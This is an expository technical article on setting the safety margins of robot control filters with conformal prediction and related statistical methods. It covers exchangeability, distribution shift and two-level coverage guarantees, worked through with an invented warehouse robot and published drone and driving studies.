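# Conformal and distributionally robust calibration of safety filters under distribution shift

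## What a safety filter is and what its margin protects against

A safety filter is a component of an automatic control system that checks whether each action proposed by another controller is safe. If the action passes the check, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter changes or replaces it. The other controller, called the nominal policy, carries out the task, such as driving a car to its destination or moving a robot along its route. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) note in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* that the check does not depend on which policy proposed the action. Engineers can therefore use the same filter with a hand-written controller or with a neural network that nobody knows how to verify directly.

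To judge an action, a safety filter must predict its outcome using a model of the system. The model may consist of physical equations or be learned from data, but either way it is somewhat wrong, so designers add a margin, r, to the safety test. If r is too small, the filter passes actions that end in an accident, and if it is too large, the robot can do very little. Two statistical methods set r from data. Conformal prediction uses the ranked errors of past runs, and distributionally robust chance constraints guard against every probability distribution within a stated distance of a reference distribution. Each method assumes something about how the recorded data relate to the conditions the system operates in, and that assumption can be wrong.

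Safety here means being able to keep obeying the rules, as well as obeying them now. A car travelling at full speed towards a wall one metre away has not hit anything yet, but no steering or braking can prevent the crash. Control theorists therefore work with a safe set, which is a set of permitted states from each of which some sequence of actions keeps the system in the set. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, compute such a set for a model car on a race track. At low speed the set reaches almost to the edge of the track, and it shrinks inward as the speed rises because a faster car needs more room to stop or turn. A filter has to keep the state inside such a set, and the designs below differ in how they intervene at its boundary.

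### The control barrier function filter

A control barrier function h assigns a number to every state x. The number is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside it. Let u stand for the action, f(x, u) for the true velocity of the state under that action, and f̂(x, u) for the velocity that the model predicts. The filter that Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) study in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* chooses, at each moment, the action closest to the proposed one among all those that satisfy

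⟨∇h(x), f̂(x, u)⟩ + γh(x) ≥ ‖∇h(x)‖ r.

The gradient ∇h(x) is the direction in which h rises fastest, and its length ‖∇h(x)‖ is how steeply h rises in that direction. The angle brackets denote an inner product, so ⟨∇h, f̂⟩ is the rate at which h changes according to the model. The positive constant γ limits how quickly the system may approach the boundary. With r = 0, h may fall no faster than γh, and this limit shrinks to zero as h does. The margin on the right is r‖∇h‖, where r is meant to bound the model's error in velocity. An error of size r can change the rate of change of h by at most r‖∇h‖.

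If the proposed action already satisfies the inequality, the filter passes it unchanged. When the action enters the model linearly, finding the closest action that satisfies the inequality is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that a computer can solve fast enough for real-time control.

The test is sound even though the model is wrong, provided that the error stays below r. Write Δ(x, u) = f(x, u) − f̂(x, u) for the error. The true rate of change of h is the predicted rate plus ⟨∇h, Δ⟩. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an inner product cannot exceed in size the product of the two lengths, so this extra term lowers the rate by at most ‖∇h‖‖Δ‖. When ‖Δ‖ ≤ r, that is no more than the ‖∇h‖r which the test has held in reserve. The true rate therefore satisfies dh/dt ≥ −γh. It follows that exp(γt)·h never decreases along the run, so that

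h(x(t)) ≥ exp(−γt) · h(x(0)).

A run that starts with h at or above zero keeps it there.

In a one-dimensional example, a cart is x metres from a wall, h = x, and in the model its velocity is exactly the commanded velocity u, positive away from the wall. The gradient is 1, so the test reduces to u ≥ r − γx. With γ = 1 per second and a margin of r = 0.2 metres per second, a cart one metre away may approach at up to 0.8 metres per second, and a cart 0.2 metres away may not approach at all. If the floor slopes and the cart drifts toward the wall at 0.2 metres per second in addition to its commanded velocity, the fastest permitted approach gives a true velocity of −x, so the cart slows as it nears the wall and never reaches it. On a level floor, the same margin needlessly keeps the cart out of the 20 centimetres nearest the wall.

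The proof uses the error only at states that the run visits, so Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues require ‖Δ‖ ≤ r throughout the trajectory rather than over every possible state and action. This makes setting the margin a statistical problem. Each run's score is its largest error, and any run whose score is at most r is safe. A run with a higher score may also be safe, because the error may happen to push the system away from danger.

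The theorem also requires that the safe set be closed and bounded, that the filtered controller respond continuously to the state, and that at every state some available action satisfy the inequality. The last condition limits how cautious a designer can make the filter, because motors and brakes have limits and a larger r leaves fewer actions to choose from. For systems with such limits, *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) recommends starting with small robustness parameters and raising them until the filter is robust enough or the actuators reach their limits.

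### The switching filter

A switching filter either passes the proposed action unchanged or hands control to a backup policy, a cautious controller that might, for example, brake hard. The choice depends on a safety value, which is the closest the system would come to failure from a given state if the best possible controller took over. Formally, it is the maximum over control signals of the minimum over time of the distance to failure. A positive value means that some controller can still avoid failure, and a negative value means that none can.

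Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) describe the usual rule in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*. The filter passes action u in state x if the predicted safety value Q(x, u) is at least a fixed threshold r, which is the margin in this design, and otherwise calls the backup policy. If Q overstates the true value by no more than r, and the backup policy can achieve that true value, then any action that passes leaves the system recoverable.

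A threshold of zero would be enough if the safety value were exact. The standard numerical method computes the value on a grid of states, and Schoellig and colleagues explain that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. For larger systems, engineers train a neural network to approximate the value. Huriot and colleagues expect such a network to err most in states that its training data represent poorly, so they consider fixed thresholds unreliable. They also assume only that the learned backup policy is the safest one available, not that it is perfectly safe.

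Another version of the design, presented in *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (Cherenson, Lee and colleagues, 2026), simulates the nominal policy for some number of steps and then the backup policy. The filter repeats this for many candidate switching times and keeps the latest one that passes the safety test. It recomputes the choice at every step, so it switches to the backup policy only if the later candidates keep failing.

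Wang and colleagues compare switching with barrier filtering. Switching is in principle the least restrictive, because the nominal policy has full control until the system reaches the boundary. But if that policy keeps pushing toward the boundary, the system can flip back and forth between controllers. The barrier filter makes smoother corrections, though both methods require someone to choose r.

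### From a worst-case bound to a chance constraint

Designers traditionally set r to the worst case, the largest error that could occur in any state under any action, but hardly anyone knows this number. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues observe that it depends on the system's operating conditions, and *Disturbance rejection control barrier functions* (2025) finds that almost all existing robust barrier designs assume a known bound on the disturbance. A designer who guesses high gets an overly cautious filter, because worst-case designs keep the system far from the boundary of its safe set, as the cart stayed 20 centimetres from its wall. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* adds that the excess caution is greatest when the real disturbances are much milder than the assumed ones.

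Some disturbances have no bound. Engineers often assume that sensor noise follows a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, in which errors can be any size, though large ones are rare. Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, point out that a system under unbounded random disturbances will eventually leave its safe set with probability one, whatever the controller does. A designer can then promise safety only for a limited time and with a stated probability.

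A requirement of that form is a chance constraint, which requires the system to stay safe with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the failure probability the designer accepts. According to *Strong Duality and Dual Ascent Approach to Continuous-Time Chance-Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025), allowing some possibility of failure often makes a controller much less cautious, even when the probability of failure is negligible in practice. This is plausible because the rarest events determine a worst-case margin.

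The strength of the guarantee depends on whether α is the failure probability for one step or for a whole run. Mestres and colleagues impose the constraint at each step and show that a per-step failure probability of α gives safety over H steps with probability at least (1 − α) raised to the power H. At 5 percent per step, this lower bound is about 0.6 percent for 100 steps. To guarantee a 95 percent probability of safety over those 100 steps, a designer must keep the failure probability per step to about 0.05 percent. Scoring an entire run by its largest error avoids the multiplication because the score covers every step.

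With run-level scores, the chance constraint becomes a condition on the margin r. If a run's score is at most r with probability at least 1 − α, then the run is safe with at least that probability. The smallest such r is the (1 − α)-quantile of the score distribution. The p-quantile is the smallest value v such that the score is at most v with probability at least p. For a list of recorded scores, it is the smallest v such that at least a fraction p of the scores are at most v.

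### A warehouse robot with 99 recorded stops

In this invented example, a warehouse robot has a switching filter whose backup policy is an emergency stop. The filter's model predicts where the robot would come to rest if it made an emergency stop after a given command. The filter passes the command only if the predicted distance between the stopped robot and the nearest obstacle is at least r. This margin has to cover overrun, the distance the robot slides past the predicted stopping point.

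The robot's engineers have recorded n = 99 emergency stops and scored each by its overrun. The i-th smallest score is i centimetres, so the scores run from 1 to 99 centimetres. These stops are the calibration data, separate from the data used to train the model. Suppose the true distribution of overruns is uniform between 0 and 1 metre. The engineers do not know this distribution, which serves only to compare their margins with the truth.

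Under the true distribution, the p-quantile is 100p centimetres. A designer who accepts α = 0.1 would need a margin of 90 centimetres, compared with 100 for the worst case. The difference is small because a uniform distribution has no tail. If one stop in a thousand hit a patch of oil and slid five metres, the worst-case margin would rise to five metres, but the 0.9-quantile would move by less than a millimetre.

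The 0.9-quantile of the recorded scores is also 90 centimetres, since 90 of the 99 scores are at or below that value and 89 would be less than nine tenths of them. Real data would not match the true quantile so exactly. Another 99 stops by the same robot would give a somewhat different quantile, and sometimes the resulting margin would be too small.

To infer anything about the next stop from past ones, the engineers must assume some connection between them. The usual assumption is that the runs are independent and identically distributed, meaning that every run comes from the same probability distribution and the outcome of one carries no information about another. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues satisfy this assumption by drawing each starting state at random from one fixed distribution and running one fixed policy from it. Successive moments within a single run are not independent, because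 each state depends on the previous one, which is another reason to record one score per run.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution that produced the calibration data and the one the system meets in deployment. A filter designed for a known error distribution is vulnerable to such a shift. Cherenson and colleagues warn that a filter built on worst-case bounds may also fail if real conditions differ from the model behind those bounds. For the robot, it is useful to distinguish three changes.

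The mix of situations the robot faces may change. If a new floor plan has longer aisles, for example, the robot will reach higher speeds and make more of its emergency stops from those speeds, but how it stops from any given speed won't change. Statisticians call this covariate shift.

The same situation may also lead to a different outcome than before, which is called concept shift. After the floor has been polished, for example, a stop from the same speed with the same load covers more distance. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) illustrates the difference with traffic lights. Under covariate shift, the numbers of cars waiting in each lane drift away from those seen in training, while under concept shift the same numbers lead to quite different traffic over the next few minutes. The distinction matters because old stops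 from high speed remain informative about new high-speed stops in the longer aisles, but none of the old stopping distances can be assumed to still hold on a polished floor.

Finally, the controller may change. If the engineers enlarge r, the filter intervenes earlier, perhaps while the robot is still moving faster, so the emergency stops it triggers are no longer like the 99 on record. The scores then come from a new distribution, even though the warehouse is the same.

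Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, make similar distinctions for systems that learn by trial and error. They separate changes in starting states, dynamics, the way a policy's actions are carried out, sensors and rewards. In their experiments, the ranking of learning methods varied with the component that changed, so success under one kind of shift is poor evidence of success under another. They do not count an ordinary policy update as a shift, because the mechanisms that generate the interaction stay the same. That exclusion is hard to accept for a margin computed from recorded runs, since an update can change the scores just as a polished floor can. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues do count policy updates as shifts. They also point out that filters are particularly difficult to calibrate,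 because calibration requires a policy fixed in advance and the filtered policy is not fixed until r has been chosen.

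## Exchangeability and the conformal guarantee

Conformal prediction uses only the ranking of the recorded scores, so it needs no formula for their distribution and works with a few dozen runs. It does require the deployment run to be comparable with the recorded ones, a condition called exchangeability. This condition is weaker than the usual assumption that runs are independent and identically distributed, but engineers can still easily violate it.

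### What exchangeability requires

Write S₁, …, Sₙ for the scores of the n calibration runs and Sₙ₊₁ for the score of the deployment run, which nobody has seen yet. In the definition that Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give, such a list is exchangeable if reordering it never changes its joint probability distribution. For every permutation σ of the numbers 1 to n + 1,

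(S₁, …, Sₙ₊₁) has the same distribution as (S_σ(1), …, S_σ(n+1)).

Under exchangeability, if someone shuffled the n + 1 scores and removed the dates, nobody could do better than chance at picking out the one from deployment.

Independent and identically distributed scores are always exchangeable. Exchangeable scores also share one distribution, but they may depend on each other. In Pólya's urn, a classical example of exchangeability without independence, each drawn marble is returned along with another of the same colour. If the urn starts with one red and one white marble, drawing red first raises the chance of red on the second draw from 1/2 to 2/3, so the draws are dependent. They are still exchangeable, because red then white has probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and so does white then red.

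Data can also be independent without being exchangeable. Ninety-nine stops on a dry floor followed by one on a polished floor may be independent, but the last will tend to have the longest overrun, and shuffling would destroy that pattern.

Angelopoulos and colleagues state that any mixture of exchangeable distributions is exchangeable. This matters for robots because all of a robot's stops may take place on one randomly chosen floor. Those stops are exchangeable, even though one long slide makes another more likely.

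### From scores to a margin

The most common version of the method, split conformal prediction, has four steps.

1. Train the model and choose the score, using data separate from the calibration runs.
2. Record n calibration runs and compute the score of each.
3. Sort the scores and compute k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
4. Use the k-th smallest score as the margin r. If k is larger than n, set r to infinity.

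If the n + 1 scores are exchangeable, the deployment score is at most r with probability at least 1 − α.

The calibration data must be separate from the training data because a model usually fits its own training runs better than new ones. Scores from the training runs would be too low, which would make the margin too small.

For the warehouse robot with 99 recorded stops and α = 0.1, k = ⌈0.9 × 100⌉ = 90. The margin is the 90th score, 0.90 metres. With only 8 recorded stops, k = ⌈0.9 × 9⌉ = ⌈8.1⌉ = 9, but there is no ninth score. The guarantee then requires an infinite margin, which would make the filter veto every command.

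The proof is a short argument about ranks. Suppose first that no two scores are equal, and sort all n + 1 of them, including the deployment score. By exchangeability, the deployment score is equally likely to hold any of the n + 1 ranks, so its rank is at most k with probability k/(n + 1). Its rank is at most k exactly when fewer than k calibration scores lie below it, and that happens exactly when it is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score, which is r. Therefore

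P(Sₙ₊₁ ≤ r) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α,

where the last step holds because k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. If scores can tie, break the ties at random and repeat the argument. A deployment score that equals r but loses the tie-break still counts as covered, so ties can only raise the coverage.

The argument also explains the "+ 1", which distinguishes the conformal margin from an ordinary quantile of the recorded scores. With 20 stops, the ordinary 0.9-quantile is the 18th smallest score, whose coverage is 18/21, or about 86 percent. The conformal rule uses the 19th smallest, whose coverage is 90.5 percent. With 8 stops, even the longest recorded overrun covers only 8/9, or about 89 percent, which is below the 90 percent target. A finite margin requires at least 1/α − 1 runs, which is 9 runs for a failure probability of 10 percent, 99 for 1 percent and 999 for 0.1 percent. Without ties, the rounding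 raises coverage above the target by less than 1/(n + 1).

The proof does not depend on the quality of the model. A poor model produces high scores and a wide margin, so the filter keeps its guarantee by hardly letting the robot move. The guarantee is also marginal, meaning that its probability is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have recorded. An unlucky set of 99 stops can leave the robot with less than 90 percent coverage, a problem that the two-level guarantees in the next section address.

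### Where the assumption breaks

Suppose the engineers treat the 10,000 time steps of one long recording as 10,000 runs. If the model's error grows steadily as the brakes warm up, each new error is larger than every earlier one, so a margin taken from the earlier errors has zero coverage, whatever α the engineers chose. Most recordings are less extreme, but neighbouring time steps still resemble each other, and we cannot use the rank argument to calculate how much this reduces coverage.

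Runs from one building are exchangeable with a future run in that building if the building does not change, but generally not with a run somewhere else. Suppose half of a company's warehouses have rough floors, on which every overrun is below 30 centimetres, and half have smooth floors, on which every overrun is above 50. The engineers pick one warehouse at random for the 99 calibration stops and another for deployment. Half the time the floors match, and coverage is 90 percent. A quarter of the time they calibrate on a smooth floor and deploy on a rough one, and the margin covers every overrun. In the other quarter they calibrate on a rough floor and deploy on a smooth one, and coverage is zero. Average coverage is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0, or 70 percent, and recording more stops in the first warehouse would not raise it.

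The remedy is to record one stop in each of many randomly chosen warehouses, so that n is the number of warehouses. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) did the equivalent with driving data in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*. Their data came in short scenes, each with several vehicle trajectories. Because trajectories from the same scene are correlated, they kept only one from each scene, chosen at random.

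They also point out that the deployment runs need not be exchangeable with each other. Moments from one new drive are correlated, but each can be exchangeable with the calibration data on its own, and then the guarantee holds for it. The failures may still happen together. That hardly matters to a driver who will face one dangerous situation in years, but the operator of a large fleet could see many cars fail on the same day.

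Keeping runs because they were interesting can make the margin too large or too small. Suppose the robot's overruns are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 metre. If the engineers saved only overruns above 50 centimetres, the margin would be about 95 centimetres, which is safe but wasteful. If they instead discarded every overrun above 80 centimetres as a malfunction, the margin would be about 72 centimetres and would cover only 72 percent of overruns.

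Some selection of the data is harmless. Luo and colleagues calibrate only on situations that turned out to be unsafe, and their guarantee covers only such situations. Their results changed little when they deleted safe examples to raise the share of unsafe ones. For the guarantee to hold, the unsafe examples must still be typical of unsafe situations in general.

### One score per run

Scoring each run by its largest error avoids the problem of dependent time steps. But a run of 80 time steps then yields one score instead of 80, and a designer who wants 99 percent coverage needs at least 99 complete runs. The calibration runs must also last as long as the deployment run, because a longer run has more time steps in which a large error can occur.

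The alternative is a separate margin for every time step. To make all of them hold at once, the designer can divide the allowed failure probability among the steps, since the probability that at least one step fails is at most the sum of the individual probabilities. With many steps, each margin must then hold with very high probability, which is a drawback seen in an early conformal filter.

*Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments* (Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann, 2023) presents a safety filter for a simulated robot that crosses a space full of other moving agents. The nominal policy is a neural network that learned to navigate by trial and error. A second network predicts where the other agents will be over the next seven time steps (0.7 seconds). Conformal prediction supplies a radius for each step, and the filter draws a disc of that radius around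 each predicted position. The filter is a third network, trained to follow the nominal policy's planned path as closely as possible while staying outside the discs.

The study allows a failure probability of 1 percent for a run of about 80 steps, or 0.0125 percent per step. By the 1/α − 1 rule, a finite radius then requires 7,999 calibration runs, but the study used only 1,000. Applied literally, its formula gives k = 1,001 and an infinite radius, so the finite discs in the experiments cannot provide a 99 percent guarantee for the whole run. Dividing the 1 percent among the seven prediction steps would have required only 699 runs, but that would cover a single prediction, and the robot makes a new one at every step.

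In 1,000 test runs with four other agents, the filter reduced collisions from 49 to 10 and timeouts from 14 to 8. The average time to reach the goal rose from 7.5 to 8.3 seconds. A version that assumed prediction errors followed a bell curve averaged 10.1 seconds because its regions were larger than necessary.

Ten collisions in 1,000 runs matches the 1 percent target exactly, but this is weak evidence for the guarantee. The theory assumes that the filter always stays outside the discs, whereas training only penalises the network for entering them. The theory also assumes that the other agents' movements do not depend on the robot, but in this simulator they follow their own collision-avoidance policy and react to the robot. Strawn and colleagues checked whether prediction errors changed when agents came close to each other, and found nearly identical errors at all but the largest distances,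 where they had less data.

Per-step margins can keep the early discs small, because predictions are more accurate for the next instant than for 0.7 seconds ahead, while a single worst-case error would inflate all the discs equally. A run-level score can recover most of this benefit. The designer first estimates the typical error at each step from the training data, then scores each run by its largest ratio of actual to typical error. The margin at each step is r times the typical error there. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the same scaling for single predictions, and the rank argument still applies because each run has one score.

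### Calibrating on the runs that went wrong

A switching filter must detect danger before it can hand control to the backup policy. The important number is therefore the miss rate, the probability that the system gives no warning when a situation is about to become unsafe. Luo and colleagues bound this rate by applying conformal prediction to unsafe situations alone.

Their system uses a predictor of the near future, such as one that forecasts the gap to the nearest car. From past data they collect the situations in which the true gap became dangerously small, and they score each one by the gap the predictor had forecast. A high score means the predictor was badly wrong. The threshold r is the k-th smallest score, and the system warns whenever the forecast gap is at or below r. By the rank argument, it misses at most a fraction α of unsafe situations.

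A miss rate of 5 percent requires at least 19 unsafe examples, and Luo and colleagues recommend about 30 to keep false alarms low. The standard approach estimates a fixed threshold's miss rate and adds a statistical allowance. By the formula they give, it needs about 600 unsafe examples at 95 percent confidence, but it provides a stronger, two-level guarantee.

On recordings of real driving in Boston and Singapore, with 50 to 70 unsafe examples and an off-the-shelf predictor, the miss rate stayed within its bound and the false alarm rate was well below 1 percent. In a second test, the system had to warn when a robot gripper's planned grasp would fail, using a neural network that estimates the chance of success. It gave false alarms for 11 percent of good grasps at a miss rate of 5 percent, and for 4 percent at a miss rate of 10 percent. When the researchers replaced the network's estimate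 with random noise, the miss rate still stayed within its bound, but the system gave false alarms for 90 to 95 percent of good grasps. The guarantee therefore does not ensure that a warning system is useful.

In all these experiments, Luo and colleagues pooled their data and shuffled it into calibration and test sets 100 times. Shuffling makes the two sets exchangeable by construction. The results show that useful false alarm rates are achievable with few examples, but not how the system would perform in a third city.

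The driving system needs a formula for danger, such as a minimum gap. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) replaces the formula with a person who watches simulated flights of a small drone and stops any that look unsafe. Each stopped flight contributes one error state, consisting of the drone's position, orientation and velocity when it was stopped. In the simplest version, the score of a new state is its distance from the nearest error state. The system warns when the score is at most r, so the suspected unsafe region is the union of balls of radius r around the error states. A refined version subtracts the distance to the nearest safe state from the score, which reduces false alarms.

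Unsafe flights are scarce, so instead of setting some aside for calibration, the researchers use full conformal prediction, in which the same data define the score and set the margin. For each recorded error state, they measure the distance to its nearest neighbour among the others, and r is the k-th smallest of these distances. Strictly, the new state should also count as a possible neighbour. Including it could only shorten the distances, so leaving it out can make r too large but not too small. With 25 unsafe flights, the smallest miss rate they can guarantee is 1/26, or 3.8 percent. If they had reserved 10 of the 25 for split conformal prediction, as they did for the rival methods, the limit would have been 1/11, or 9.1 percent.

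The guarantee extends from single states to whole flights. A flight ends when it first becomes unsafe, so each unsafe flight has exactly one error state, its last. The system is silent at that state with probability at most α, and it can be silent throughout the flight only if it is silent there, so the same bound applies to the whole flight. The bound holds even if the system checks hundreds of correlated states during the flight.

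In a second experiment, a policy flew a simulated drone through a gate using camera images. One of the researchers watched 200 flights and stopped 45. The average miss rate stayed below α for each of the four image-compression methods tested, so the approach does not depend on a low-dimensional state.

Conformal calibration depends on having data that include the relevant failures. In a room with pillars on both sides, Feldman and colleagues calibrated for a 5 percent miss rate using only flights that started on one side. The miss rate rose sharply as they moved more of the test flights to the other side, where the drone hits different pillars. It stayed near 5 percent when a quarter of the calibration flights had also started on that side.

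### What event the guarantee covers

The theorem limits how often a score exceeds the margin. Whether that prevents harm depends on how the score relates to harm, and calibration data that contain only scores cannot show this relationship, however large the sample.

Feldman and colleagues turned their warning system into a filter by adding a backup policy that steers the drone towards a previously recorded safe flight. The original policy crashed in 52 percent of simulated flights, so with α = 0.1, crashes without a warning should occur in at most 0.1 × 0.52, or 5.2 percent, of flights. In a demonstration of 50 flights with the backup policy, 14 percent crashed. The theorem covers the alarm under the original policy, but not whether the backup policy can still save the drone. In larger trials the crash rate was close to the figure this calculation gives, but the researchers rightly call this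 a heuristic guarantee. When they instead barred the original policy from entering the suspected region, 32 percent of flights crashed because the altered policy failed in new places, a problem that a later section discusses.

They then tested the filter on a real drone. One researcher reviewed 100 simulated flights and flagged 52, for reasons such as passing too low over a table or flying through a ladder. In 30 real flights, the filtered drone generally kept away from these hazards. The guarantee here concerns what the reviewer would have flagged, so it doesn't cover dangers the reviewer overlooks.

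The warehouse robot has the same problem because its score measures only overrun. Suppose its distance sensor places a shelf 30 centimetres too far away. The filter passes a command with a predicted clearance of 95 centimetres, when the real clearance is 65. The robot then makes an emergency stop, overruns by 80 centimetres and hits the shelf. The run still counts as covered, because the overrun is within the 90-centimetre margin.

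A better score would be the difference between the clearance the filter predicted and the clearance that remained after the stop. This score combines sensor error with overrun, and would have been 110 centimetres for this stop, well above the margin. Recalibrating with it would extend the guarantee to misplaced shelves. The guarantee would still not cover loads that topple when the robot brakes hard, because the robot could drop its load at every emergency stop without any score exceeding the margin.

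## Average, calibration-specific and state-specific guarantees

The engineers of the warehouse robot have a conformal margin of 90 centimetres, and they may report that an emergency stop stays within it with 90 percent probability. That sentence can mean at least four things:

1. If many teams each recorded 99 stops, computed a margin and then made one more stop, about 90 percent of those last stops would stay within their own team's margin.
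2. With the margin from these particular 99 stops, at least 90 percent of future stops will stay within it.
3. At least 90 percent of stops will stay within it at every speed, with every load and at every spot in the warehouse.
4. With 90 percent probability, no stop in the coming year will exceed it.

The rank argument proves only the statement about many teams, which is the marginal guarantee. The others need more data, further assumptions or both.

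### Coverage for the calibration set in hand

Once the engineers have recorded their 99 stops, the margin and its coverage are fixed, although the engineers do not know the coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues derive its distribution across calibration sets. If the scores are independent and identically distributed, without ties, the coverage of the k-th smallest score follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. For k = 90 and n = 99, the mean is 90 percent and the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points. About 46 percent of calibration sets give the robot less than 90 percent coverage, and about 6 percent give it less than 85 percent.

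Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, object that the guarantee of conformal warning systems holds only on average across calibration datasets. In a toy problem, they calibrated many predictors for an error limit of 5 percent, each on its own dataset. The predictors met the limit on average, but many individually missed it. A designer with one dataset gets only one predictor, which may be among those that miss the limit.

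They are right about the marginal guarantee, but a designer who is setting a single margin can fix the problem by choosing a higher score. Let q be the true (1 − α)-quantile of the scores, which nobody knows. If the score distribution is continuous, a margin has coverage of at least 1 − α exactly when it is at least q. Suppose the designer uses the j-th smallest score. It lies below q exactly when at least j of the n scores lie below q. Each score does so independently with probability 1 − α, so the number B of such scores has a binomial distribution, and

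P(coverage is below 1 − α) = P(B ≥ j), where B ~ Binomial(n, 1 − α).

The designer picks the smallest j that brings this probability down to β or less. This gives the two-level guarantee that the margin has coverage of at least 1 − α for all but a fraction β of possible calibration sets. The calculation uses only n, α and j, so the designer still needs no formula for the score distribution.

Suppose the robot's engineers choose α = 0.1 and β = 0.05. The 94th score is too small for 6.1 percent of calibration sets and the 95th for 2.5 percent, so they use the 95th, which is 0.95 metres. This adds five centimetres to the margin and reduces the share of calibration sets that give an inadequate margin from 46 percent to 2.5 percent.

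Farid and colleagues considered such a reduction difficult within conformal prediction and turned to PAC-Bayes theory instead. It bounds a predictor's true error by its training error plus an allowance that grows as training moves the predictor further from its starting point. The bound holds for all but a chosen fraction of training sets. For a simulated drone flying among obstacles, they used 10,000 environments to train the starting point and another 10,000 to optimise the bound. The bound guaranteed at most 12.8 percent wrong predictions, and the true rate was 10.1 percent. The same data can both train and certify the predictor, whereas the binomial count requires a score fixed beforehand. However, the count needs much less data to set a single margin.

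The count requires independent runs, and Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that exchangeability is not enough. Suppose the robot makes 100 stops with 100 different loads in random order, and each load always gives its own distinct overrun. The scores are exchangeable, but the first 99 loads determine which one comes last. Given those loads, the 95th smallest of the first 99 scores covers the last stop with probability either one or zero, and the probability is zero for 5 percent of calibration sets.

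They also show that full conformal prediction, which Feldman and colleagues used for their drone warnings, has no general two-level guarantee, even with independent data. For a contrived score, nearly a fraction α of calibration sets give zero coverage. More natural scores may behave far better, but a designer would have to show this separately.

### How many runs the two-level guarantee needs

Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, compare the exact binomial calculation with two approximations. These rely on the inequalities of Hoeffding and Bernstein, which limit how far a count of independent events is likely to stray from its average. The Hoeffding version takes the quantile of the recorded scores at the level

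1 − α + √(ln(1/β) / (2n)).

For the robot this is 0.9 + 0.123 = 1.023. Quantile levels cannot exceed 1, so the formula gives no finite margin, although the exact method gives a margin of 0.95 metres on the same data.

The table lists the minimum number of runs needed for a finite margin. The two-level columns use Long and colleagues' figures for β = 0.05, and the marginal column follows from the 1/α − 1 rule.

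| α | Marginal | Two-level, exact | Two-level, Bernstein | Two-level, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 14 | 86 | 47 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 29 | 172 | 170 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 59 | 343 | 639 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 299 | 1,712 | 15,178 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 2,995 | 17,119 | 1,499,866 |

The exact figures are based on the highest recorded score, which is the largest margin the data can supply. This margin is too small only if all n scores lie below q. The probability of that is (1 − α)ⁿ, so n must be large enough to bring it down to β or less. The required n grows roughly in proportion to 1/α. Hoeffding's inequality does not use the small variance of rare events, and its required n grows with 1/α². At a failure probability of 0.1 percent, it requires 500 times as many runs as the exact method.

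The two-level guarantee requires about three times as many runs as the marginal one, a much smaller increase than in some comparisons. For a 5 percent miss rate, the standard approach that Luo and colleagues cite requires about 600 unsafe examples, but an exact calculation requires only 59.

Higher confidence also requires relatively few extra runs. At α = 0.1, lowering β from 5 percent to 0.1 percent raises the minimum from 29 runs to 66. Lowering α by the same factor would require far more.

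### Coverage in particular states

Even a margin with exactly 90 percent coverage can fail every time in some situations. Suppose 5 percent of the robot's stops happen on ramps, where it always overruns by more than a metre, and overruns on level floors are uniform between 0 and 1 metre. The 0.9-quantile of all overruns is about 94.7 centimetres. A margin set to this quantile covers 94.7 percent of stops on level floors and none on ramps. Data from more stops in the same proportions would make the estimate of the quantile more precise but would not improve coverage on ramps.

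*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) shows how uneven coverage can be. If situations are weighted by how often they occur, then for any share g, coverage can be below 1 − α/g in at most a share g of situations, because otherwise they alone would produce more than the fraction α of misses allowed overall. With α = 0.1, at most a fifth of situations can have coverage below 50 percent. If g is 0.1 or less, however, the bound is zero or negative, so a tenth of situations may have no coverage at all.

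This gap is serious for a safety filter, which passes most actions unchanged and intervenes mainly in rare states near the boundary of the safe set. If engineers calibrate on ordinary operation and the filter intervenes in 2 percent of decisions, a margin with 90 percent coverage could be too small for every intervention. Farid and colleagues give a similar toy example, in which one run in eight ends in failure and the predictor with the fewest errors never gives a warning. It misses every failure but is wrong only 12.5 percent of the time. Luo and colleagues calibrated on unsafe situations alone, so the more common safe ones did not dilute the error rate.

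More generally, engineers can sort the runs into a few groups, such as ramps and level floors, and compute a separate margin from each group's scores. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that each margin has marginal coverage of at least 1 − α within its own group. But each group needs at least nine runs for a finite margin at α = 0.1. Among 99 stops, only about five would be on ramps, so the filter would have to veto every command there until the engineers recorded more. A two-level guarantee that holds for ten groups at once requires even more runs. Dividing β = 0.05 equally among the groups leaves 0.005 for each, which requires 51 runs per group, or 510 in total, compared with 29 for a single margin.

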